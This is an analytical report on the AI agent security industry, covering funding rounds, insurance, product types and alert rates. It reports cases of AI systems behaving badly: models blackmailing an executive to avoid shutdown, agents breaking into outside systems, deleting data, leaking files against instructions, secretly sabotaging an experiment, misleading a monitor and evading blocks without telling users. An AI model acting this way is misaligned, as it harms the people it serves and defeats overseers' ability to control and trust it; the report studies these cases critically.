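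The Agent Control Standard began outside OWASP. According to 01net's *Agent Control Standard Launches Open Framework for Runtime Governance of AI Agents*, one of its creators is the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells agent security, but anyone may use the specification free of charge and no single company controls it. Microsoft has a separate project with a similar purpose and the same initials, the Agent Control Specification. If platforms split between the two, companies could end up writing their rules twice.

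Either version depends on platforms adopting it and on companies writing sensible rules. A rule that blocks every payroll query is easy to write. But Meta's agent gave bad advice in answer to an employee's question, and preventing that while still letting the agent answer such questions would require software to judge whether the advice was right.

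## WitnessAI's funding round and why investors pay for agent security

Several start-ups sell software that helps companies control their agents. One, WitnessAI of Mountain View, California, raised $58 million in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The technology news site TechCrunch used the round to explain why investors were funding protection against rogue agents and shadow AI.

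Sound Ventures, the actor Ashton Kutcher's investment firm, led the round. It invested early in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it can profit both from the spread of agents and from the protection that companies buy against them. Fin Capital, Qualcomm Ventures, Samsung Ventures and Forgepoint Capital Partners also took part (WitnessAI, 2026). *WitnessAI Raises $58M to Help Enterprises Move Faster With AI*, a post by the company's chief executive (Caccia, 2026), also lists Silver Buckshot Ventures, a fund founded by the cybersecurity journalist Nicole Perlroth. Google Ventures and Ballistic Ventures had led an earlier round of $27.5 million in 2024. The new money took the total above $85 million, according to Arghire's *WitnessAI Raises $58 Million for AI Security Platform*.

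WitnessAI says its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, grew by more than 500% in twelve months, and that its staff grew fivefold. It did not publish the revenue itself, so growth of 500% could mean an increase from $1 million to $6 million or from $10 million to $60 million. The company describes its customers by industry, such as airlines and utilities, without naming them.

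The company planned to spend the money on selling in more countries and developing its product. It also announced two new features for agents, both available that month. One shows which agents are active, which tools they use and what data they share, and the other blocks malicious prompts before they reach an agent. Caccia was also considering selling through internet providers and firms that run other companies' computer systems, according to Axios' *WitnessAI nabs $58M to secure enterprise AI*.

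### The agent that threatened blackmail

Barmak Meftah, a partner at Ballistic Ventures, explained the demand for such products with a story on TechCrunch's podcast. An employee tried to stop an AI agent from pursuing its goal. The agent searched the employee's inbox, found inappropriate emails and threatened to forward them to the board. In Meftah's view, the agent thought it was protecting the employee and the company.

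If this happened, it was a striking case of overreach. But Meftah told the story secondhand and didn't name the company, the agent or the model, so nobody outside can check it. The missing names don't show that the story is false, because a company would have good reasons to keep such an episode quiet. Meftah's firm owns part of WitnessAI, so it gains if companies fear their agents.

The story also closely resembles an experiment that Anthropic published seven months earlier. Someone may have retold the experiment as a real event, or a real agent may have done what models had already done in tests. Without a log or a named witness, the story illustrates what investors worry about but is poor evidence that companies face this problem.

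### Anthropic's blackmail experiment

In June 2025 Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models wrote to the executive and threatened to expose him, though nobody had told them to do anything malicious. VentureBeat quotes one message that offered to keep the affair confidential if he cancelled the "5pm wipe".

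In the text-only version of the test, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96% of the time, according to The Decoder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so about as often. The rate was 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1.

These percentages come from a scenario that Anthropic built so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and NDTV notes that the models had only binary options. A real office agent could usually complain to another manager or accept the decision, so the percentages don't estimate how often one would blackmail someone. The Decoder adds that Anthropic had tailored the scenarios to its own models, which makes comparisons between developers unreliable.

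*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) takes the criticism further by comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers were too ready to see what they hoped to find. It argues that many studies use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem crafted to draw out unethical behaviour, and then report that behaviour as evidence of scheming. The blackmail test is open to this objection because putting a secret affair and an imminent shutdown in the same inbox seems contrived.

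One of Anthropic's own results weakens the objection that the model was only playing along with an obvious story. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail about 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was being tested. If it had only been playing along, it should have blackmailed more often in the cases it described as tests. A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it has detected a test, but the gap is large. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some 2025 models were capable of blackmail under pressure, but it provides almost no evidence of how often that pressure arises at work.

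### Newer models pass, but the test has worn out

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on this evaluation, meaning it never resorts to blackmail. Anthropic thinks the blackmail seen in earlier models came mainly from what models learn before safety training, and that its safety training at the time did too little to discourage it. That training was mostly chat conversations without tool use, so it prepared models poorly for work as agents.

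Training a model on scenarios similar to the test, with examples in which it resisted temptation, cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, less than Anthropic expected. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma. Because these conversations were so unlike the test, the improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations.

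Anthropic's run of perfect scores, which it counts from Haiku 4.5, is less reassuring than it sounds. Willison quotes the technical report on that model, in which Anthropic declined to publish full results for these scenarios because the model often wrote that it was being tested. The company did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in a real situation of this kind.

Passing also doesn't mean a model will respect other limits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which came after Haiku 4.5, broke into an outside organisation's machine in January 2026.

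*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated two of Anthropic's scenarios with models from several vendors. In one scenario, every model refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the other, which tested blackmail, the models either refused or ran out of space while seeming to head for a refusal. The paper concludes that a proper test now needs harder, less public scenarios, because developers may have trained their models on the published ones.

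*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for such scenarios. In one simulation, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with an experiment at an AI laboratory and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs, hiding what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the ten other models never did in 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. The researchers caution that the rates can't be used to rank developers, because they searched deliberately for failures and adjusted the scenario to particular models.

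Another simulation comes closer to Meftah's story. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was hiding a payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the model sent details from his files to a lawyer. He told it to stop, but it later warned the investors while he was away. It used its access to private files against the person it was working for, apparently in a good cause, though it made no threat. A company would want to know about an agent that did this, even if the agent was right about the fraud.

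The best-documented real case is public, unlike Meftah's. In February 2026 a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used Python library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent. By his account, quoted in Schneier (2026), *Malicious AI*, the agent then published a personal attack on him to shame him into accepting the code. One commenter on Schneier's post objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. The objection is sound, because the case would be misuse if the agent's owner had asked for the attack. The case shows that agents can be used to pressure people, but the agent used no private data, so the case does not support the part of Meftah's story about the inbox.

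### How fast companies are adopting agents

Investors' case for agent security rests on four claims, none of which requires the blackmail story to be true: companies are adopting agents quickly, existing security tools miss what agents do, the losses will be large, and independent vendors can survive alongside the companies that sell models and cloud services.

Start-ups often support the claim about adoption with a forecast from the research firm IDC, which expects companies to run more than a billion agents by 2029. Dina (2026) reports in *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents* that this would be about 40 times as many as in 2025. The forecast implies that companies ran about 25 million agents in 2025 and that the number will multiply by about two and a half every year for four years.

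Current use is more modest. In a McKinsey study cited by Axios, around one in four respondents said their organisations were scaling up agents meaningfully. Both figures could be right, because a few large companies might run enormous numbers of agents. The number of agents is a poor guide to how much companies will pay to protect them, since a thousand short-lived agents that summarise public web pages need less protection than one invoice agent with access to payroll.

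Some of the enthusiasm for agent security comes from customers that are also investors. Gordon (2026) reports in *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity's $125 million round to police AI agents* that SoftBank's Vision Fund invested in Zenity, an Israeli agent security company, and that SoftBank's telecoms business, which uses the product, praised it. A customer that invests has at least seen the product at work, but it also gains if its praise persuades others to buy.

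The claim about adoption is the best supported of the four. The cases at Meta, Replit and PocketOS show that companies already let agents act on real systems, and none of the evidence suggests that companies are pulling back.

### What older security tools miss

Caccia argues that traditional tools fail because they search for keywords or watch network traffic, neither of which shows what an agent is doing as it works. MSSP Alert published a stronger claim, that such tools are "architecturally blind" to agents' use of other software. Matan Bar-Efrat, who runs the start-up Rein Security, argues that the risks are completely new and hidden from most security teams (Wheatley, 2026, *Rein Security raises $25M to rein in insecure AI agents*).

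Neither the payroll database's log nor a network monitor would record an agent's purpose, so neither would show that the invoice agent had no reason to read salaries.

The case for a new product is much weaker for controlling access. A company can remove payroll from the invoice agent's token without buying one. Hugging Face found its intruders in its security logs, and staff at WorkOS and Britain's AI Security Institute noticed agents because of unusual activity on their systems.

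A company can justify new security software if its agents need sensitive access for some tasks but must not use it for others. A company that has never reviewed its agents' permissions would do better to review them first, because this is cheaper and protects against more kinds of failure.

### How large the losses might be

Perlroth, whose fund invests in WitnessAI, told Axios that unless companies can use AI safely, they will lose data, or have it tampered with, "on a scale we've never seen". Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency who sits on WitnessAI's board, predicted that adversaries would target agents to reach a company's data. Both know the subject well, but neither gave figures for these risks.

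The losses on record are far smaller. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), which carries a Reuters report from late August, states that the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's agents caused no reported damage. That is probably right if damage means a published financial loss, but it understates the harm, because Claude Opus 4.7 deleted an account and took users' chat histories. Financial loss was also the least common kind of harm in Cyera's collection of accidents.

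Known losses are a weak guide to future ones, because companies hide many incidents and agents are gaining access to more valuable systems. A hijacked agent that can change suppliers' bank details could cost a company millions. But forecasts about attacks often mix this danger with misuse, in which criminals use AI against a company. The insurance broker Aon expects nearly 20% of cyberattacks to involve generative AI by 2027, according to Claims Journal. Most of those would presumably be misuse, which software that watches the company's own agents would do little to stop.

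### What insurers will pay for

Insurers are a useful check on the claim that losses will be large, because they lose money if they misjudge the risk. Claims Journal reports that there is little claims history for AI-driven losses so far, which makes the risk hard to price. QBE, an Australian insurer, treats AI as "a risk amplifier, not a fundamentally new cyber risk", and still covers conventional cyber incidents that AI causes. Bar-Efrat, by contrast, describes completely new risks. But QBE has a commercial interest in its view, because it sells policies and customers would not welcome hearing that their cover no longer applied.

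Most cyber policies are written for security events, such as an employee stealing data or an attack that takes down a server, but an agent can cause a loss without any such event. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the specialist insurer Armilla AI, says cyber policies will clearly cover some losses from agents. He thinks the harder cases are those with no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of a credential.

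Insurance cover for the invoice agent might depend on who initiated the access. If a fraudster hijacks the agent and steals salary records, the company has an attacker and a theft to report. A clerk who uses it to look up colleagues' pay resembles the dishonest employee that policies already describe. But if the agent reads payroll by itself while looking for £2,140, the insurer may argue that the token was valid and nobody broke in, and the company would reply that nobody had permitted the access. Unless the policy addressed such cases, the outcome would depend on the meaning of "unauthorised", as it does in law.

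Deletions raise the same problem. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of PocketOS, where an agent caused a serious loss by deleting databases, without any outside attacker.

Reports differ on whether insurers are excluding such losses. Claims Journal found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, and that few were adding exclusions. Its report drew on analysts and eight executives at major companies. Some of the executives said parts of the industry were discussing narrower exclusions. One would exclude losses from a failure in a single model or platform that hurt many customers at once. Another concerns an agent that works as designed but makes an expensive decision, which some insurers may not count as a cyber event.

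Other reports are more pessimistic. In July, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). In November, Erin Kenneally argued that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it, and that many companies had lost cover without knowing, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it benefits from the view that they are currently guessing.

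Part of the disagreement may come from looking at different policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. General liability insurance mainly covers harm to other people and their property. A company could therefore keep its cyber cover and still lose protection against customers' claims over what its AI agent did.

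Hinton also reports Kenneally's figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure depends heavily on what counts as an incident. For example, network security does not stop a chatbot from giving a customer bad advice, but it would have kept the agent out of WorkOS.

Companies can buy separate cover from Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL for AI models that underperform, give false answers or infringe copyright. These risks are not quite the same as an agent entering a database it was not meant to access. A company that uses agents should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers a loss in which an agent used a valid credential and no attacker was involved.

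### Whether independent vendors can survive

Microsoft already sells software for overseeing agents, and Anthropic builds checks into Claude Code. A start-up therefore has to offer something that the makers of agents don't, or do the same job better. Caccia told TechCrunch that WitnessAI chose a part of the problem that OpenAI could not easily absorb, which left it competing mainly with older security companies.

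A company may have good reason to buy agent security from an independent supplier. If it uses agents from Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, it may want one product to monitor them all. It may also want someone besides the agent's maker to judge an agent's behaviour, particularly after OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite a warning.

LangChain, whose software helps developers build agents, is an encouraging comparison for WitnessAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had built in features that once set LangChain apart. LangChain added monitoring and testing products, and still raised $125 million in October 2025 at a valuation above $1 billion. The comparison is limited, though, because LangChain makes tools for developers, and large companies tend to prefer buying security from their existing suppliers.

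Many security start-ups have already given up their independence. The deals below are among the most prominent of 2025 and early 2026.

| Announced | Buyer | Company bought | Its business |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Security for AI models and applications |
| July 2025 | Palo Alto Networks | CyberArk | Control of powerful accounts, including those of machines |
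| August 2025 | SentinelOne | Prompt Security | Control of how employees use AI |
| September 2025 | Cato Networks | Aim Security | Security for companies' use of AI |
| September 2025 | F5 | CalypsoAI | Testing and protection of AI applications |
| September 2025 | Check Point | Lakera | Defences against prompt injection and similar attacks |
| September 2025 | CrowdStrike | Pangea | Protection for AI applications |
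| January 2026 | CrowdStrike | SGNL | Access decisions made at the moment of each request |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | Promptfoo | Security testing for AI applications |

CyberArk was by far the largest acquisition, at about $25 billion, but it was an established company that had protected people's and machines' accounts long before agents became common. The AI specialists were smaller, and five of them agreed to sell within about six weeks in August and September 2025. One was Aim Security, which had disclosed EchoLeak three months earlier. Most of the buyers were established security or networking companies, but OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo shows that model companies also want to do some of this work themselves.

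These sales weaken the claim that independent vendors will survive, but investors can still make money from a sale if the price is high enough. F5 valued CalypsoAI at $180 million, while CrowdStrike agreed to pay about $740 million for SGNL. *Onyx raises $113M to keep humans in control of AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that the agent security start-up Onyx raised that sum in July 2026 at a valuation of about $640 million, four months after it began operating publicly. A sale at SGNL's price would return little more than the newest investors put in, and a sale at CalypsoAI's price could leave them with a loss, depending on their terms.

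If a larger company buys a customer's supplier, the product may become one feature of a bundle the customer doesn't want, or stop working with agents made by the new owner's rivals. A company choosing a start-up should make sure it can move its rules and logs to another product.

### Larger rounds after the summer

Agent security companies raised nearly $250 million in almost two dozen deals in 2025 up to 15 December, according to an estimate by PitchBook, which tracks private investment, reported by Axios. The average deal was roughly $11 million. WitnessAI's January round alone equalled almost a quarter of the total raised.

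The later rounds were often larger. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes a product that checks the add-ons companies install for their agents. *Mint Security raises $35M to stop AI agents going off script* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers Mint and Bay, two start-ups that check what agents do.

| Company | Announced in 2026 | Raised | Some of the investors | Reported by |
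|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straiker | June | $64 million | Marathon Management Partners, Citi Ventures, Workday Ventures | Dina |
| Onyx Security | July | $113 million | Bessemer | Dina |
| Zenity | August | $125 million | Norwest, SoftBank Vision Fund 2, Hitachi Ventures | Gordon |
| AIR Security | September | $50 million | – | Townsend |
| Rein Security | October | $25 million | Glilot Capital, Sienna Venture Capital | Wheatley |
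| Bay | November | $50 million | Battery Ventures | Stanciuc |
| Mint Security | December | $35 million | Accel, Dell Technologies Capital | Stanciuc |

These seven rounds add up to $462 million, almost twice PitchBook's estimate for 2025. The comparison is rough because PitchBook may define the category differently, but it probably understates the growth, since the $462 million excludes all smaller deals of 2026. The total also excludes companies that protect data more generally and now advertise control of agents. Two of these are Cyera, which raised $400 million in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Cyera raises $400M more amid AI agent security push*), and Sentra, which raised $150 million in November (Riley, 2026, *Sentra raises $150M to control what AI agents can reach*).

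Zenity made the most direct use of the summer's incidents. Its chief executive, Ben Kliger, told Gordon that the break-in at Hugging Face was "an industry-defining moment". In its funding announcement, Zenity (2026) accurately cites the break-in as an example of harm without a malicious prompt or an attacker. But it exaggerates in describing agents as "goal-obsessed" and certain to keep gaining privileges until they finish a task. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and Anthropic's research model gave up in replays when it was allowed to.

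Zenity's investors were less dramatic. Gordon quotes a partner at Norwest and SoftBank's security chief on the growing use of agents and the need for control. Journalists also made the connection. Stanciuc cites the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins to explain what Mint is for, and Dina (2026), in *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*, links the Zenity round to OpenAI's agents.

The incidents probably did not cause Zenity's funding round. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July and Zenity announced the round on 3 August, and investors usually take longer than two weeks to agree a deal of that size. WitnessAI and Straiker raised their money before the public knew of any break-in. The incidents may have made later rounds easier, but no investor has said so plainly.

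The incidents are also less relevant to most customers than the marketing implies. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off filters and told their models to hack something, and a bank has no reason to do either with its invoice agent. Hugging Face did not run the agents that attacked it, so a product that monitors a company's own agents would not have covered them. Rein at least recognises this problem and pitches protection against other people's agents as well.

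Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, sees investment in agent security as strong evidence that the wider agent market is maturing (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The investment is better evidence of what investors expect. Paying customers would be stronger evidence of a maturing market, but WitnessAI has published a growth rate but not the underlying revenue, and Kliger declined to discuss Zenity's profitability.

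### The $1.2 trillion forecast

The largest figure cited for this market is a forecast that AI security software will be worth $800 billion to $1.2 trillion a year by 2031. TechCrunch attributed the forecast to an analyst, Lisa Warren, in its article about WitnessAI, but did not explain how she had calculated it.

The research firm Gartner forecast in July 2025 that worldwide spending on information security would reach $213 billion that year and $240 billion in 2026. These totals cover every kind of security software, as well as services and equipment. Warren's upper figure for AI security alone is five times Gartner's total for 2026.

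Total spending will grow by 2031, but probably not by enough. If it kept rising by 12.5% a year, roughly the rate Gartner expected for 2026, it would reach about $430 billion (240 × 1.125⁵). AI security is only part of that total, yet the $1.2 trillion figure is nearly three times as large, and even the lower figure of $800 billion is almost twice as large. For total spending to reach $1.2 trillion, it would have to grow by 38% a year for five years, and all of it would have to count as AI security.

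If IDC's growth rate continued after 2029, companies would run more than six billion agents in 2031, and the forecast $1.2 trillion would come to about $190 per agent. A company might well pay that to protect an agent that handles its invoices, but it would not pay that for billions of agents that do small jobs with no sensitive access. Security suppliers also usually charge large customers less per unit. The forecast therefore depends on both an enormous number of agents and a high average price for protecting them.

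Investors in WitnessAI don't need anything close to this. If companies spent 2% of Gartner's 2026 total on controlling agents, the market would be worth $4.8 billion a year, enough to support several successful companies but probably not all of those now raising money.

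## What agent security products do and how well they are shown to work

WitnessAI, Zenity and their rivals are spending the money they have raised on many competing products. Agent Security Index, an online directory, listed 102 tools for securing AI agents on 20 November 2026. Its report *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) had listed 83 less than four weeks earlier. Some of the increase is probably due to existing products being added to the directory late.

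Most of these products do one or more of six jobs, and the invoice agent's payroll search shows how the jobs differ. The agent can't match a payment of £2,140, so the model generates a request to search payroll. The scaffolding sends that request to the database using a token with a senior accountant's permissions.

| Kind of product | What it sees | What it decides on | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
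| Discovery | The agent exists and can reach payroll | Whether the company knows about the agent and has approved it | The search itself |
| Identity and credentials | The agent's account wants payroll data | Whether the account has permission at that moment | The reason for the search |
| Checks on plugins and tools | The add-ons the agent uses | Whether an add-on is malicious, flawed or unapproved | Harm that an agent does with sound add-ons |
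| Gateway | The request and the reply | Fixed rules about tools and data | Requests that take another route |
| Runtime control | The request and the steps before it | Whether the search fits the agent's job | Bad actions that look normal |
| Testing before release | Similar searches in a trial | Whether the agent passes | Situations that nobody tried |

### Finding agents and limiting their credentials

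Discovery products search a company's devices, cloud accounts and business software for agents. Mint Security advertises that its product shows each agent's owner, connections, access and use. An administrator who opened the invoice agent's entry could see that it has access to payroll and ask why. That might fix the problem before the agent ran a search, but only if somebody reads the entry and knows what the agent is for.

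Some agents are hard to find. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, reports that agents built inside customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials and get past device and identity controls. Such an agent may run on the software supplier's servers, where a scan of the company's laptops would not find it. Because it uses an employee's credentials, the access log would name the employee rather than the agent.

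WitnessAI detects agents partly by their use of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to other software. According to MSSP Alert's *WitnessAI Extends Its LLM Protections to AI Agents*, the product classifies a session as an agent's when it involves a request for access to an outside MCP server, a program that offers tools through MCP. This check might miss an invoice agent with a built-in database connection, although WitnessAI also searches for agents in other places, such as programmers' machines.

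Identity products give each agent its own account, narrow permissions and credentials that expire. Some can issue a token for a single task. An agent matching invoices would get a token for the ledger only. It would have to request another for payroll, and the software could refuse the request or refer it to the head of payroll. But if the administrator had copied the accountant's permissions into the new system, including access to payroll, the software would approve the request.

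Many companies do not yet use expiring tokens. Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), an interview with an executive named Apelblat about a security vendor's research, reports that 51% of agents' external actions rely on hard-coded credentials, meaning ones written into the agent's code or settings. It also reports that 65% of chatbots with agent abilities had never been used but still had working credentials. The vendor benefits from alarming figures, but a company can delete an unused agent without buying anything.

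### Checking the add-ons

Agents increasingly install plugins, MCP servers and skills (packaged instructions and code) that strangers wrote. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* points out that these add-ons run with the agent's permissions. A tampered skill for reading invoices could therefore use the invoice agent's token to open payroll.

AIR Security, a Sequoia-backed company, sells protection against unsafe add-ons for AI agents. Its Filter product reads an add-on's code, checks the software it depends on, and runs it in isolation to see what it does. If the add-on looks unsafe, Filter blocks the installation and suggests an alternative. Defend monitors agents as they work, and Control lets a company set policy and withdraw a bad skill from thousands of agents at once.

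A single check is not enough because add-ons change. SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026) gives the example of a skill that passes review in March and is rewritten by its maintainer in June. AIR therefore keeps rechecking components after a company has approved them. AIR (2026) says customers can trace every agent that depends on a component that turns out to be malicious. Such tracing would have been useful after the attack on LiteLLM.

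AIR's own research is good evidence that the problem exists. The company found more than 17,800 public add-ons, with 6.7 million combined installations, that took instructions from unverified outside sources. According to Sequoia Capital, a malicious skill built by researchers passed every scanner and reached more than 26,000 agents through a trusted marketplace. In another study, AIR took control of roughly 134,000 agents through 925 skills that depended on dead links.

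These results are much weaker evidence that AIR's product works. An unverified source is a risk, but most of the 17,800 add-ons may be harmless. AIR also chose the cases that other scanners missed, and a rival could presumably find cases that AIR misses. SiliconANGLE reports that AIR filters out roughly 27% of the add-ons it finds online, but a buyer can't tell whether that reflects good detection or an overcautious filter without knowing how many of the filtered add-ons were dangerous.

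None of this would stop the payroll search at £2,140, because every add-on involved could be sound.

### Inspecting requests and judging behaviour

A gateway sits between an agent and its tools, so requests and replies pass through it. If the company sets a fixed rule that the invoice agent may not query payroll, the gateway will block the query even though the agent's token allows it. The rule is useless if the agent can connect to payroll directly. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises companies to place the control between the agent and the resource, where the agent can't bypass it. Here, the payroll database would have to refuse the agent's account unless the request comes from the gateway.

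Some products that work this way also keep better records. APERION Smartflow, listed in Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*, can pause a risky action until a human decides, and it keeps a hash-chained log. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. This would help an investigator who suspected an agent of editing its own records.

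Fixed rules have some experimental support. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang, who works for a security vendor, describes telling five leading models to cheat and then applying one fixed policy to their tool calls. Successful cheating fell by about 79%. Because the models were told to cheat, the experiment is better evidence about misuse than about overreach.

Runtime control also checks whether a request makes sense given the agent's earlier actions. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of an agent that reads a support ticket, loads a skill and opens a database connection. Each step looks ordinary. A product can use session tainting, which labels text from an untrusted source and carries the label through later steps. If the agent then tries to delete a table, the product can trace the instruction back to the ticket, which was not an authorised source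 for it.

This method suits a hijack. If a fraudster's invoice contains a request for salaries, the product can trace the payroll search to the invoice and block the search. In the overreach case, there is no such request to trace, so the product has to recognise that reading salaries is a poor way to match invoices.

Mint's product learns from an agent's past behaviour and looks for departures from it. This works if the invoice agent rarely searches payroll. But if the agent regularly fails to match payments, it might search payroll several times a week from its first day, and the product could learn to treat those searches as normal. Mint also offers policy settings for sensitive data, and a rule covering salaries would catch the search whatever the agent had done before.

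Zenity makes the more ambitious claim that its platform "deterministically allows, modifies or blocks an action before it occurs" by understanding the agent's intent. Modifying an action could be useful here, for instance by letting the search return expense repayments but not salaries. A deterministic system always gives the same answer to the same input, but that answer can be wrong. Zenity may mean only that the platform strictly enforces its decision once it has inferred the agent's intent, in which case its reliability depends on how it makes that inference.

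An agent's own explanations are an unreliable guide to its intent. When Claude Mythos 5 wrote that real systems were simulated, Anthropic's monitor mostly accepted the claim. An agent reading salaries could likewise write "checking the payroll ledger to complete the reconciliation", which would give a monitor an ordinary business reason for the access.

Microsoft is trying an option between allowing an agent's action and blocking it. *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions when they stray* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Guardian Agents, which monitor other agents and restrict their access when they behave riskily. The invoice agent might lose access to payroll but keep access to the ledger, so it could continue working. But if the restriction came only after its first payroll search, the agent would already have read the salaries.

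Products can also refer doubtful actions to a human, but in a survey reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, and only 49% could audit every action an agent took.

### Testing an agent before release

Palo Alto Networks offers behaviour testing, which lets a company test an agent before using it for real work. The most useful test for the invoice agent would be to give it a payment with no matching invoice and see where it looks. If it opened payroll, the company would learn that its token allowed too much access before any real salary was at risk.

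A tester has to think of that case first, and common tests built on planted instructions leave it out.

Zou (2025) argues in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that fixed tests also give companies false comfort about hijacking, because the attacks don't adapt to the agent. In public contests run by Gray Swan, attackers caused 60,000 policy violations and had a 100% success rate against 50 agents from ten laboratories. Zou also reports only one violation in every 25 chats, so the 100% must mean that attackers eventually broke every agent. That rate implies about 1.5 million chats, far more than a company is likely to run when testing one agent. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so a fraudster could reuse someone else's attack.

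### Why most alerts may be false

Runtime control products have to find a few bad actions among a great many harmless ones, so even a product that rarely misclassifies an action can produce mostly false alarms.

Mint claims to catch 99% of serious threats while sending fewer than 10% of routine agent actions to a human (Faisal, 2026, *Mint Security Launches With $35 Million*). Suppose a large company's agents make 100,000 requests a day and 10 of them are bad. A product that catches 99% of the bad requests and flags 10% of the 99,990 harmless ones will raise about 10 real alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about one alert in a thousand will be real.

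The general formula for the share of alerts that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where *p* is the share of requests that are bad, *d* is the share of bad requests that the product catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Here *p* is 0.0001 and *d* is 0.99. The results below assume that a human needs one minute for each alert.

| Harmless requests flagged | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Time to check them all |
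|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | About 10 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 10 | 1% | 17 hours |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 10 | 9% | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 10 | 50% | 20 minutes |

At the top rate, the company would need about 21 people just to check alerts. They would see a real alert roughly once every 17 hours of checking, and by then they would probably be approving everything.

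The first row uses the least favourable reading of Mint's claim. "Fewer than 10%" could mean 9% or 0.5%, and some of the reviews may be approvals that the customer asked for, such as a human check on every payment. Stanciuc reports that Mint built its own models partly to cut down on alerts. Catching every bad request instead of 99% would barely change the share of alerts that are real. Reducing false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would make alerts about nine times more likely to be real.

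The share of alerts that are real also depends on how common bad requests are, and nobody seems to have published that figure for ordinary companies. If one request in 100 were bad and the product flagged 1% of harmless ones, about half of its alerts would be real. In a vendor's demonstration where half of the requests are attacks, the same product would look almost perfect, because about 99% of its alerts would be real.

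Scale makes the problem harder. The security company Sweet says its software reviews more than a billion events a day, SecurityBrief US reports. At that volume, one false alarm per million events would produce more than 1,000 false alarms a day across all its customers. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports many false alarms in a related task, when Amazon's cloud business tested whether AI models can tell real security flaws from safe code that looks risky. Judging an agent's actions is a different task, but it also requires software to recognise when something suspicious is fine.

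A rule that bars the invoice agent from querying payroll avoids this problem. It catches every payroll search and never stops legitimate work, because matching invoices never requires payroll data. The company should reserve judgement-based alerts for requests that a fixed rule can't settle. This also leaves fewer requests to judge.

### What Mint found about blocked agents

A product could block suspicious actions automatically instead of raising alerts, but Mint's research suggests that agents sometimes get around blocks. Faisal reports that roughly a third of agents looked for a workaround after a basic security policy had blocked one of their actions. About a fifth of these attempts worked, and two-thirds of the agents that got past a restriction did not tell the user.

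If each agent tried only once, about 7% of blocked agents would get around the block (⅓ × ⅕), and 4% to 5% would do so without telling anyone. The share of agents that eventually succeed could be higher, because the one-in-five success rate is a share of attempts and an agent can try several times. The summary line of Faisal's article blurs this distinction by suggesting that one in five agents succeeds.

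More importantly, the figures come with no sample size or method. Faisal doesn't say which agents Mint studied, whether they were doing real work for customers, or what the policy blocked. Mint does not appear to have published the underlying study. The company sells software to stop agents from getting around rules, so it gains from a high number.

The definition of a workaround could change the result a lot. Suppose a policy stops the invoice agent from attaching a file to an email, and the agent types the invoice number into the message instead. This is a sensible way to finish the job if the policy was meant to block malicious attachments, but a breach if it was meant to keep the number inside the company. A study that counted both cases as workarounds would exaggerate the danger.

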